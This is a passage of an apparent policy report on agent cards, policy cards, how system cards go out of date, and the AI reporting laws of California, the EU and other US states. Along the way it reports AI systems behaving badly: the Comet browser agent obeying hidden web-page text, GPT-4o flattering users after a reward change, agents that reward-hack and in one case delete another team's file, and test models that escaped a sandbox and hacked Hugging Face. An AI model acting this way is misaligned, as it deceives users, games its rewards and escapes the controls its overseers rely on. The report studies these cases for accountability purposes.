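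OpenAI is in the best position to report on its agent, because it makes the model and the scaffold and can observe how people use them. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer with limited network access and asks for approval at the checkout. Its dedicated card covers misuse, false statements, fairness, cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other subjects. ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the index that signs its requests to websites with a cryptographic key, which lets a site's owner check where they came from. The same chat window handles simple questions and actions on websites, so users may not realise that a request will have consequences outside the conversation.

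Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, needs a report more, because users cannot easily intervene once it has started a task. Security researchers found in 2025 that it could treat hidden text on a web page as a command, and that a malicious link could extract data from services connected to the browser. Perplexity makes the browser and has direct access to the environment where the agent works, so it could test Comet on malicious pages and publish the results, whoever supplied the model. Divided control between Perplexity and the model's supplier therefore does not explain the lack of published safety tests.

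Website owners also need information about Comet, although they may have no relationship with Perplexity. Many sites have a robots.txt file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. Perplexity argues that its assistants need not follow robots.txt because they act for a user, as a human assistant would. The internet company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to avoid blocks, and Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Other agents are hard to recognise too. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a site can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Website owners cannot opt out of visits they cannot detect, so an agent report should explain how to recognise the agent.

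Control of a HubSpot Breeze agent is divided, which makes the agent harder to report on. A business customer creates the agent by filling in a template, and decides which events will start it and which actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. Neither HubSpot nor the customer could write a complete report alone, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

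HubSpot and its customers could divide the work in much the same way as the maker of a model and the maker of a product. HubSpot could test a few typical agents with the default settings and publish the results. A customer would then only have to list what it had changed, such as a removed approval step or access to another database, and test those changes. But HubSpot would have to publish its results first, and when it reported a test by an outside security firm at the end of 2025, it gave neither the methods nor the results. That leaves customers without a baseline for their own tests. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documentation for the model alone may be falsely reassured.

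### Agent cards and policy cards

Companies can find it difficult even to learn which agents they have. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* reports that companies may create thousands of agents without a clear record of who is responsible for them. The practitioners in that study wanted agent cards to show executives who owns an agent and how risky it is, and to help security staff limit the damage it could do.

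The practitioners also wanted the card to include evidence of "least privilege", which means that an agent can reach only the data and tools it needs. Suppose an employee of the shoe retailer can open all 50,000 customers' orders and uses an agent to settle one claim. An attacker who takes control of the agent can read all 50,000 customers' orders if the agent inherits the employee's access, but only one order if the agent's access is limited to that one. The model is the same in both cases, so a report on the model alone would not show this difference.

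The Agent2Agent cards that agents use to find one another contain much less safety information, and *We Have All the Cards* warns that even a signed card may contain false claims. Only six of the 30 agents in the index supported the Agent2Agent protocol, all of them business platforms.

A policy card contains software-readable rules for a running agent. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file with ten required sections, including the agent's scope, rules, obligations, logging requirements and applicable laws or standards. Each rule names an action and states when the agent may take it, must refuse it or must refer the decision to a person.

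For example, a bank's payment agent may pay up to £2,000 by itself if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7, the recipient is not new and a few other checks raise no concerns. It must refer the payment to a person if the risk score is 0.7 or higher, or if £1,000 or more would go to a new recipient. It must refuse if the identity checks failed or the payment matches a sanctions list.

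Suppose a customer wants to send £500 to a new recipient, and nothing about the payment is suspicious. The first rule does not allow it, because the recipient is new. The second does not refer it to a person, because the amount is below £1,000, and the third does not forbid it. Mavračić presents these rules as a selection from the card, so another rule may settle the case. But publishing such a file lets an outsider find a possible gap without access to the agent.

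Whether a policy card counts as a transparency artefact depends partly on who can read it. A private file on the bank's server can control the agent, but outsiders learn nothing from it. Mavračić suggests that companies might encrypt their cards so that only authorised agents and regulators can read them, which would help the regulator but not the bank's customers.

A published policy card shows outsiders how its owner wants the agent to behave, which is part of the purpose of a transparency artefact, but not how the agent actually behaves. Mavračić similarly calls model cards descriptive and policy cards normative. The bank's card allows for some failures, with a target of 1% for the share of payment attempts that break the rules. At that rate, an agent that attempted 10,000 payments in a month would break the rules 100 times.

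Readers also need to know what enforces the rules. In Mavračić's proposal, either the agent can read and apply its own card or a separate gateway can check each action. If the rules are only further instructions to the model, a malicious web page may cause it to ignore them. A separate gateway can block a forbidden payment whatever the model produces, if it receives accurate information about the payment. The proposal includes worked examples for banking, medical triage and military planning, but no results from agents in live use, so it offers little evidence of how well either arrangement works.

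A policy card therefore works best as an attachment to an agent report. The report should state which version of the rules was active during testing, what enforced them and how often the agent broke them.

### Whether agent reports repeat model reports

One objection is that an agent report would mostly repeat the report on its model. OpenAI's appendix on Dots gives this objection some support. For biological and cybersecurity capabilities, it refers readers to the results for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the new tests also produced similar results for Dots and for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and related attack work in both agents. Severe misbehaviour in difficult workplace tests was similarly rare, at 0.84% for Dots and slightly more for Codex.

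However, Codex is also an agent, so the comparison shows only that two scaffolds from one company gave similar results. This is weak evidence that an agent will behave like its model in a chat window, or that another company's scaffold would make as little difference. OpenAI also had to run the tests to discover the similarity.

The appendix contains two findings that the model's results could not have supplied. Violations became more common as Dots worked through longer sequences of tasks. Human testers also found weaknesses that OpenAI reduced by changing the confirmation rules, without training a new model. A business would want to know about both before giving Dots access to its email.

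Agent reports can avoid most of the repetition by linking to the model's results on subjects such as virology, as OpenAI does, and concentrating on permissions, approval and long tasks. But OpenAI covers Dots in an appendix, so readers have to look for it in section 12 of a card named after GPT-6 Astra, and they may look in the wrong place if OpenAI later gives Dots a different model.

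## How reports go out of date as deployed systems change

If OpenAI replaces the model in Dots, its appendix on Dots will describe an agent that nobody can use any more, even though the name will be the same. Any product can change soon after its maker tests it, so readers need to know whether a card still applies to the version they are using.

### When two deployments count as the same system

If two deployments counted as the same system only when every part was identical, correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would make a 200-page card obsolete. Most users probably think of a product as the same system as long as its name stays the same, but that standard would miss changes in behavior. GPT-4o kept its name in April 2025 when the model behind it began to flatter people.

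It is more useful to ask the question separately for each statement in a card. Two deployments are the same, as far as a statement is concerned, if nothing that the statement depends on has changed. After a change to the system prompt, for example, a description of the training data still holds, but a refusal rate may not. (Some laws require a new report once a developer has "substantially modified" a model, which leaves much the same question open.)

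Seven parts of a deployed system can change separately:

| Part | A change that users may not notice | Statements that may stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A newly trained version under the old name | Almost any test result |
| System prompt | A new instruction about tone or politics | Refusal rates, claims of neutrality |
| Safeguards | A filter that blocks fewer requests | How often misuse succeeds |
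| Tools | Access to web search or email | What the system can read, change or leak |
| Routing | More questions go to a cheaper model | Error rates for the whole product |
| Memory | The assistant starts using past conversations | Privacy, and whether two users get similar answers |
| Default settings | Less reasoning before each answer | Scores measured at a higher setting |

The parts of a deployed system change at very different speeds. A new model snapshot must be trained and tested, while an employee can edit a system prompt in minutes. Memory can change with every conversation, so an assistant may treat two users differently even if its maker has changed nothing.

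Changes to default settings are easy to overlook because the weights stay the same. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 an "effort" setting, which controls how extensively the model reasons and lets users trade off accuracy against cost. If a company whose product is built on Opus 4.5 lowered this setting to save money, its customers might no longer get the performance Anthropic measured.

### Sixty days with one card

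Suppose a company launches a chat assistant and publishes a card the same day. On day 10 it rewrites the system prompt to make answers shorter. On day 25 it adds web search. On day 45 it replaces the model snapshot with one that has had further training, but keeps the product's name. The system's other four parts stay the same.

| Statement in the original card | Days 0–9 | Days 10–24 | Days 25–44 | Days 45–59 |
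|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training data ends in March 2026 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unknown |
| The model solves 82% of a set of maths problems, without a system prompt or tools | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unknown |
| The assistant refuses 1% of harmless requests | Holds | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The assistant cannot open web pages | Holds | Holds | False | False |
| The filter on users' messages, tested alone, catches 95% of a set of requests about weapons | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
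| The company deletes conversations after 30 days | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

"Unknown" means that the statement may still be true, but the company's evidence no longer supports it. By the end, two of the six statements hold, one is false and three are unknown. Every statement in the card was correct on the first day, but someone who reads it on day 50 can't tell which statements still hold without a list of the changes.

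The maths result applied to the product's model for 45 days and the refusal rate for only 10, because the refusal rate depends on more parts. Developers therefore face a trade-off, since the results that depend on the fewest parts stay accurate longest but reveal least about the product. For example, a change to OpenAI's cyber safeguards would not affect the results in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because the tests were run with those safeguards switched off.

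Old evidence can also become valid again. If the company restored the original snapshot on day 50, the maths result would apply, but the refusal rate would still be unknown because the system prompt would be different.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) were among the first to measure how models changed while their product names stayed the same, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 the same questions. In the first version of their paper, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

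The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program could score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. They tested both versions on numbers that were not prime and found that the March version had mostly been guessing "prime" and the June version "not prime". They concluded that Chen and colleagues had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability.

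In a later version of the paper, half of the numbers were not prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. This drop is much smaller, but the 84% score makes it unlikely that the March version was only guessing. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the June version not working through the problem step by step when asked. The model may therefore have kept some ability that it no longer used in response to the same prompt.

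The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers to 50 problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct. They were right that the drop was poor evidence of worse programming, but the new format would have broken a product that ran GPT-4's answers directly. Developers should tell customers about such changes, and test ability in a way that a change of format cannot distort.

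### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the snapshot behind GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's later and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

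Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the earlier snapshot, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, OpenAI had used the name "GPT-4o" for the old snapshot, the new snapshot, and the new snapshot with the edited system prompt.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the update on maths, programming, chat and personality. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff had also tried the model by hand, and a small number of users had received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

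The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the new version because users had responded well. A/B tests detect flattery poorly because people may well prefer the version that flatters them.

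The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Developers use reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely, so the source of the ratings affects how a model behaves. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases users' saved memories made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that they generally did.

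At the time, OpenAI described its safety tests in system cards for big launches. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, did not announce it proactively, and later admitted that the release notes contained too little information. To show outsiders what to look for, OpenAI could have added half a page to GPT-4o's card explaining that the snapshot had changed, that training now used thumbs-up data, that nobody had specifically tested for sycophancy and that some testers had doubts.

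The card could not have given a rate of sycophancy, because OpenAI had not measured one before launch. A card in the usual style might even have been falsely reassuring by reporting the good results. OpenAI has since promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Grok in May 2025

Three weeks later, xAI's chatbot Grok began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing xAI's normal review. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not publish the person's name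 or the exact wording of the change.

A report on Grok's model could not have shown this, because according to xAI only the prompt changed. A system card could have included the approved prompt and listed who was allowed to edit it and who checked the edits. Readers who compared that prompt with Grok's strange answers would have had reason to suspect that something else was influencing the answers.

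No card could have recorded the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in advance, and a person who evades a review is unlikely to update the documentation. A card that described the review rule would also have misled readers, because an employee could get around it. Evidence of how well the rule worked would have been more useful. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Readers would have had warning that the controls were weak if the card had recorded that first failure.

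xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### What each remedy catches

Developers and outsiders have tried or proposed at least six ways to keep readers up to date. The table shows how each would probably have worked in the two cases.

| Remedy | GPT-4o in April 2025 | Grok in May 2025 |
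|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot names | Would have shown that the model had changed | No help, because the snapshot stayed the same |
| Dated changelog inside the card | Helpful if it covered changes to the product | Little help with an unauthorised change |
| Short update to an earlier card | Could have described the new training signal and the missing test | No help until xAI knew of the change |
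| Published system prompt | Would have shown Sunday's fix, but not the cause | Would have shown the change, if the published copy updated automatically |
| Reward Report | Would have recorded the new use of thumbs-up data | Little help, because training had not changed |
| Public tracker | Could have measured the flattery, if it tested for it promptly | Would probably have missed such a sudden change |

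The simplest remedy is to give each version of a model a fixed name. OpenAI offered the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 through its API under names ending in 0314 and 0613, for 14 March and 13 June. This allowed Chen and colleagues to compare them, and programmers could keep using the older version while testing the newer one. People using the ordinary ChatGPT application in April 2025 could not choose between versions of GPT-4o in this way. Even a dated name does not identify the prompt or filters used with the model.

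A developer can correct errors in a card without updating it to cover later changes to the system. Anthropic made nine entries in the changelog for its Opus 4.5 card between 24 November and 5 December 2025. The most important corrected a statement that Anthropic had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It had actually trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets, though the reported scores came from questions it had not used in training. Four entries fixed typing errors or captions, and none of the nine recorded a change to the released model. Readers who see a recent date in such a changelog could easily assume that the card describes the current product.

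Short updates save developers from rewriting what has not changed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 and described the approach to safety as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The three cards appeared within about four months, and readers need all of them for a full account. A short update is most useful if it lists what has changed, which old results still apply and which tests the developer has repeated.

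Publishing system prompts discloses the part of a deployed system that is easiest to change, but most companies keep theirs private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that only Anthropic and xAI, of the eight developers it covers, published system prompts for their main systems. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude web and mobile apps and logs changes to them, but these prompts do not apply to its API, and the published text omits the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

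xAI's own prompts show that publication is not enough. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic replies, the company partly blamed a prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. That sentence did not appear in the history of its published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. The programmer Simon Willison recommended that xAI's public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Asking the chatbot is not a reliable alternative. One user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, but Willison noted that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

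In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert, Dean and colleagues designed a document for systems that keep changing. A Reward Report records what the designers want the system to optimise, how they measure it, which effects they expect and what they observe after release. It also sets a schedule for updates, lists events that should trigger an earlier update, and keeps a log of changes. The researchers wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022.

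The Reward Report fits the GPT-4o case better than the other formats, since the trouble apparently began with a change in what OpenAI rewarded. A team that had to write down the purpose of the thumbs-up signal might also have asked whether people give a thumbs-up to flattery. But a Reward Report depends on the company's honesty and diligence. The worked examples illustrate the format but do not show that a busy product team would keep a report up to date.

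Public trackers depend less on the developer. The security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 78 reports, one for each model release, based on 17 benchmarks. Every chart has a measurement date, and the site has a changelog. One benchmark measures sycophancy, so a tracker like this might have detected the problem with GPT-4o if it had tested the update.

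Models with the same family name can also behave differently. Gray Swan's newest reports include two models that Google released under the name Gemini 4, dated six days apart. On the benchmark for "reward hacking", Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

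A tracker has gaps too. Gray Swan had results for 54 models on its chemical weapons benchmark but for only 20 on reward hacking. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents readers from checking them. Because it publishes one report per release, it may miss later changes to the prompt or the filters.

No single remedy covers all seven parts. A developer could come close by giving each configuration of a product its own version number, updating that number whenever any part changed, and publishing a dated list of the changes. A card could then state which version produced each result. Memory would still be a problem because its contents differ for each user, but the list could at least record when the developer changed how memory worked.

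### Cards written by software

Regular updates take time, so researchers have tried to automate the writing. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CardGen, a program that searches a model's paper and code repository for relevant passages and has a language model write the card from them. Human raters compared eight versions of each of 50 cards, one written by people and seven by different language models. Their scores for each quality are effectively a ranking from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

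The human cards averaged 1.92 for completeness, while those by Claude 3 Opus, the best model, averaged 7.28. The human cards scored highest for accuracy with 6.66, just ahead of Claude 3 Opus with 6.56. Liu and colleagues also warned that if a paper exaggerates what a model can do, the generated card may repeat the exaggeration.

These models are now old, but newer studies have found similar weaknesses. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Language models wrote a card from the paper alone, and the researchers compared it with a reference card based on all three sources. The best model left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and 30% of those in the reference data cards.

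The reference cards are an imperfect standard because other language models wrote them. The best-scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had also selected the passages those models used, which may have given it an advantage. When Zhang and colleagues gave it all the sources, its cards hardly improved. They concluded that the omissions came mainly from its difficulty using long documents. Better models should reduce that problem.

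*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tests two tools on 48 detailed cards for popular models on Hugging Face. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. MCGenie writes a new card from the model's files and any associated paper.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| MCTidy: facts fully kept from the original, median card | 93.8% |
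| MCTidy: facts fully kept from the original, worst card | 47.9% |
| MCTidy: sections with misplaced content | 28 of 1,440 (1.9%) |
| MCTidy: sections with invented or misread content | 147 of 1,440 (10.2%) |
| MCGenie: cards with no errors found | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| MCGenie: average number of faulty sections in the other cards | 1.41 |

MCTidy only had to move text around, but it also added material, most often in the sections on intended users and ethics (15 of the 48 cards for each section). For example, it named businesses and educators as intended users of models whose developers had not mentioned them. A user could mistake these additions for the developer's considered judgment about who should use the model.

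The figures for MCGenie are less certain, because language models did the checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also one of the two main judges, and a third model settled disagreements. The researchers did not confirm the reported errors by hand. The judges usually had only the files that the card cited, so they could easily have missed contradictions in other files.

In one of its errors, MCGenie reported that OpenAI's speech-recognition model whisper-large-v3 splits sound into 80 frequency bands, and cited the associated paper. That paper describes earlier Whisper models, and the configuration file for version 3 gives the number as 128. A developer that uses such software to regenerate its cards after every release could repeat the mistake each time unless the software can identify the most recent source.

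Some facts are not in any source, so better software cannot supply them. Results for combinations of groups, such as older women, were missing from 44 of the 48 original cards and 41 of MCGenie's. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers from the 26 repositories that had one, the section for these results was empty in all 26. MCGenie was instructed to write "Insufficient information" in such cases, which is right because a plausible guess is worse than a gap that readers can see.

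The limitation matters more for a commercial chatbot than for a model on Hugging Face, because outsiders cannot read the chatbot's files. Software that tried to describe GPT-4o on 26 April 2025 would have had only the sparse release notes and the results of its own tests. It might have measured the flattery, but it could not have discovered that OpenAI had changed the training signals or that some testers had doubts, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed either fact.

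A developer's own software has much better sources because it can read the company's deployment records. It could update the snapshot name, prompt version, list of tools and filter settings whenever one of them changed, and mark the test results that the change might affect, much like the entries marked "Unknown" in the 60-day example. This would be more reliable than having a language model rewrite the whole card. People would still explain the reasons for a change and decide which tests to repeat. In April 2025, the correct entry for sycophancy would have been "not tested" until a new test produced a number.

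## When the law requires a report, and reports that cover a whole developer

In April 2025, OpenAI could decide for itself whether its update to GPT-4o needed a new card. Laws in California and the EU now limit that choice for the largest developers. The legal duties differ in what a report must describe and when it is due, but most require a report on a model when the developer releases it. This covers ordinary launches but misses many product changes and models that a company uses only internally.

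### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations in its original training run and 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning would be a frontier model.

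The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

Every frontier developer has to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with its own website and a way to contact it. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarise four things:

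- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else it did to follow its own published safety framework.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

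A developer can meet the duty by including this information in a system card or model card, so SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that this would stop companies from quietly dropping the practice as competition intensified. But the law requires much less than Mitchell and colleagues recommended. A report can comply without giving error rates for any group of users, and a company that builds a new shopping agent on an old model does not have to publish a report.

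The law also doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists changes that would lead the company to update a report under EU rules, but has no separate test for California. It is unclear whether an update like the one to GPT-4o would count. A new system prompt, like the one that changed Grok's answers in May 2025, probably would not, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

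Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

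*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence about risks before governments commit to stricter rules, but agrees that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

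### Duties for models and systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models must publish the training-data summaries described earlier and document the model. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they comply.

Providers that sign the relevant chapter of the Code fill in a Model Documentation Form when they put a model on the market, keep it up to date and store old versions for ten years. The form includes the model's architecture, licence, training process and energy use. The Commission's AI Office can request the parts meant for regulators, and developers who build on the model can request the parts meant for them. The Code encourages providers to publish information from the form but does not require it.

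Models with "systemic risk" need a second document, the Safety and Security Model Report. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In the report, the provider explains to the AI Office how it assessed the most serious risks and why it considers them acceptable. The report is normally due before the model goes on the market. The provider must publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

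OpenAI treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as one document with two names. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has similarly drafted an example safety framework that draws on both sets of rules. But the rules for updates differ. OpenAI says it will update a report under the EU rules if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks, such as further training, a serious incident, or new uses or integrations that materially increase risk. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria.

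The EU's duty is better designed than California's in this respect. If OpenAI gave Dots access to a new kind of account and this materially increased the risk, the EU rules could require an updated report even though the weights had not changed. But that report would go to the AI Office, and a business that uses Dots might never see it.

The duties for high-risk systems come closest to the product reports proposed earlier. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, will have to document the whole system, including its purpose, data, tests and human oversight, before putting it on the market. The employer will receive instructions for use. An amendment to the Act has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

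| Document | Object described | When it is due | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | A frontier model | At or before release, and again after a substantial modification | The public |
| California safety framework | A large developer's procedures | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| California internal-use summary | Risks from a large developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state |
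| EU Model Documentation Form | A general-purpose model | At release, with later updates | The AI Office and downstream developers, on request |
| EU Model Report | A model with systemic risk | Before release, with updates when its conclusions no longer hold | The AI Office |
| EU high-risk documentation | A system with a particular use | Before release, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities and the system's buyers |

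### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has also opened a register of large frontier developers, so under its law the state tracks developers as well as individual models.

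Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, partly addresses ARI's objection. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on published frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples, although the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

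### Four disputed releases

Developers and their critics have often disagreed about whether a release needed a report. Two disputes from 2025 are useful tests of SB 53's wording, although the law did not yet apply.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it intended to publish a card once the model was generally available. SB 53 makes no exception for experimental releases. Paying subscribers could use the model for ordinary tasks, so it would be difficult for Google to argue that it had shared the model mainly for evaluation. If the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations, the same release today would probably require Google to publish a report on the first day.

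OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. OpenAI presumably meant that it had more capable models. That would not matter under SB 53, which covers even a company's second-best model if training it took enough computing power. But OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law would have applied. A programmer choosing a model needs to know its weaknesses whether or not the law covers it.

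The first public dispute under SB 53, in February 2026, was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, not whether it had published a report. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

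OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards are necessary only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and experts' judgment, it said, GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

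OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but that is hard for a company to show when it explains its rule in the same report that applies it. The evidence about autonomy was also indirect, since OpenAI relied on substitute tests and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. This complaint was about missing content. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, with risk tiers from 1 to 3. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September assigned no tiers and used an older internal scheme, the Preparedness Framework, under which Astra received the highest rating for cybersecurity risk.

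OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

This reply works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI's governance framework has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, so a missing tier there is unsurprising. For cyber offence, Astra's "critical" rating gives readers much of the information that a tier would. The complaint is strongest for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. The Astra card includes relevant tests, such as how often the model tried to get around a prohibition, but readers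 cannot tell which tier the results would put the model in.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments it makes under its own framework and their results. A court would have to decide whether the summary may leave out the tier. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Both complaints came from an outside group that compared one public document with another, which supports ARI's description of how enforcement would work. The complaints also show a benefit of the law, because a company that departed from its own framework before 2026 was breaking only a promise.

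### Models that stay inside the company

A report due at release does not cover a model that only the company can use, though such a model can still harm outsiders. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. OpenAI itself revealed its incident, and none of this triggered SB 53.

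Under the law's definitions, OpenAI did not owe the public a report on the two models because it had not deployed them. It would have had to notify the state of any "critical safety incident", but three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute whether each of those conditions was met.

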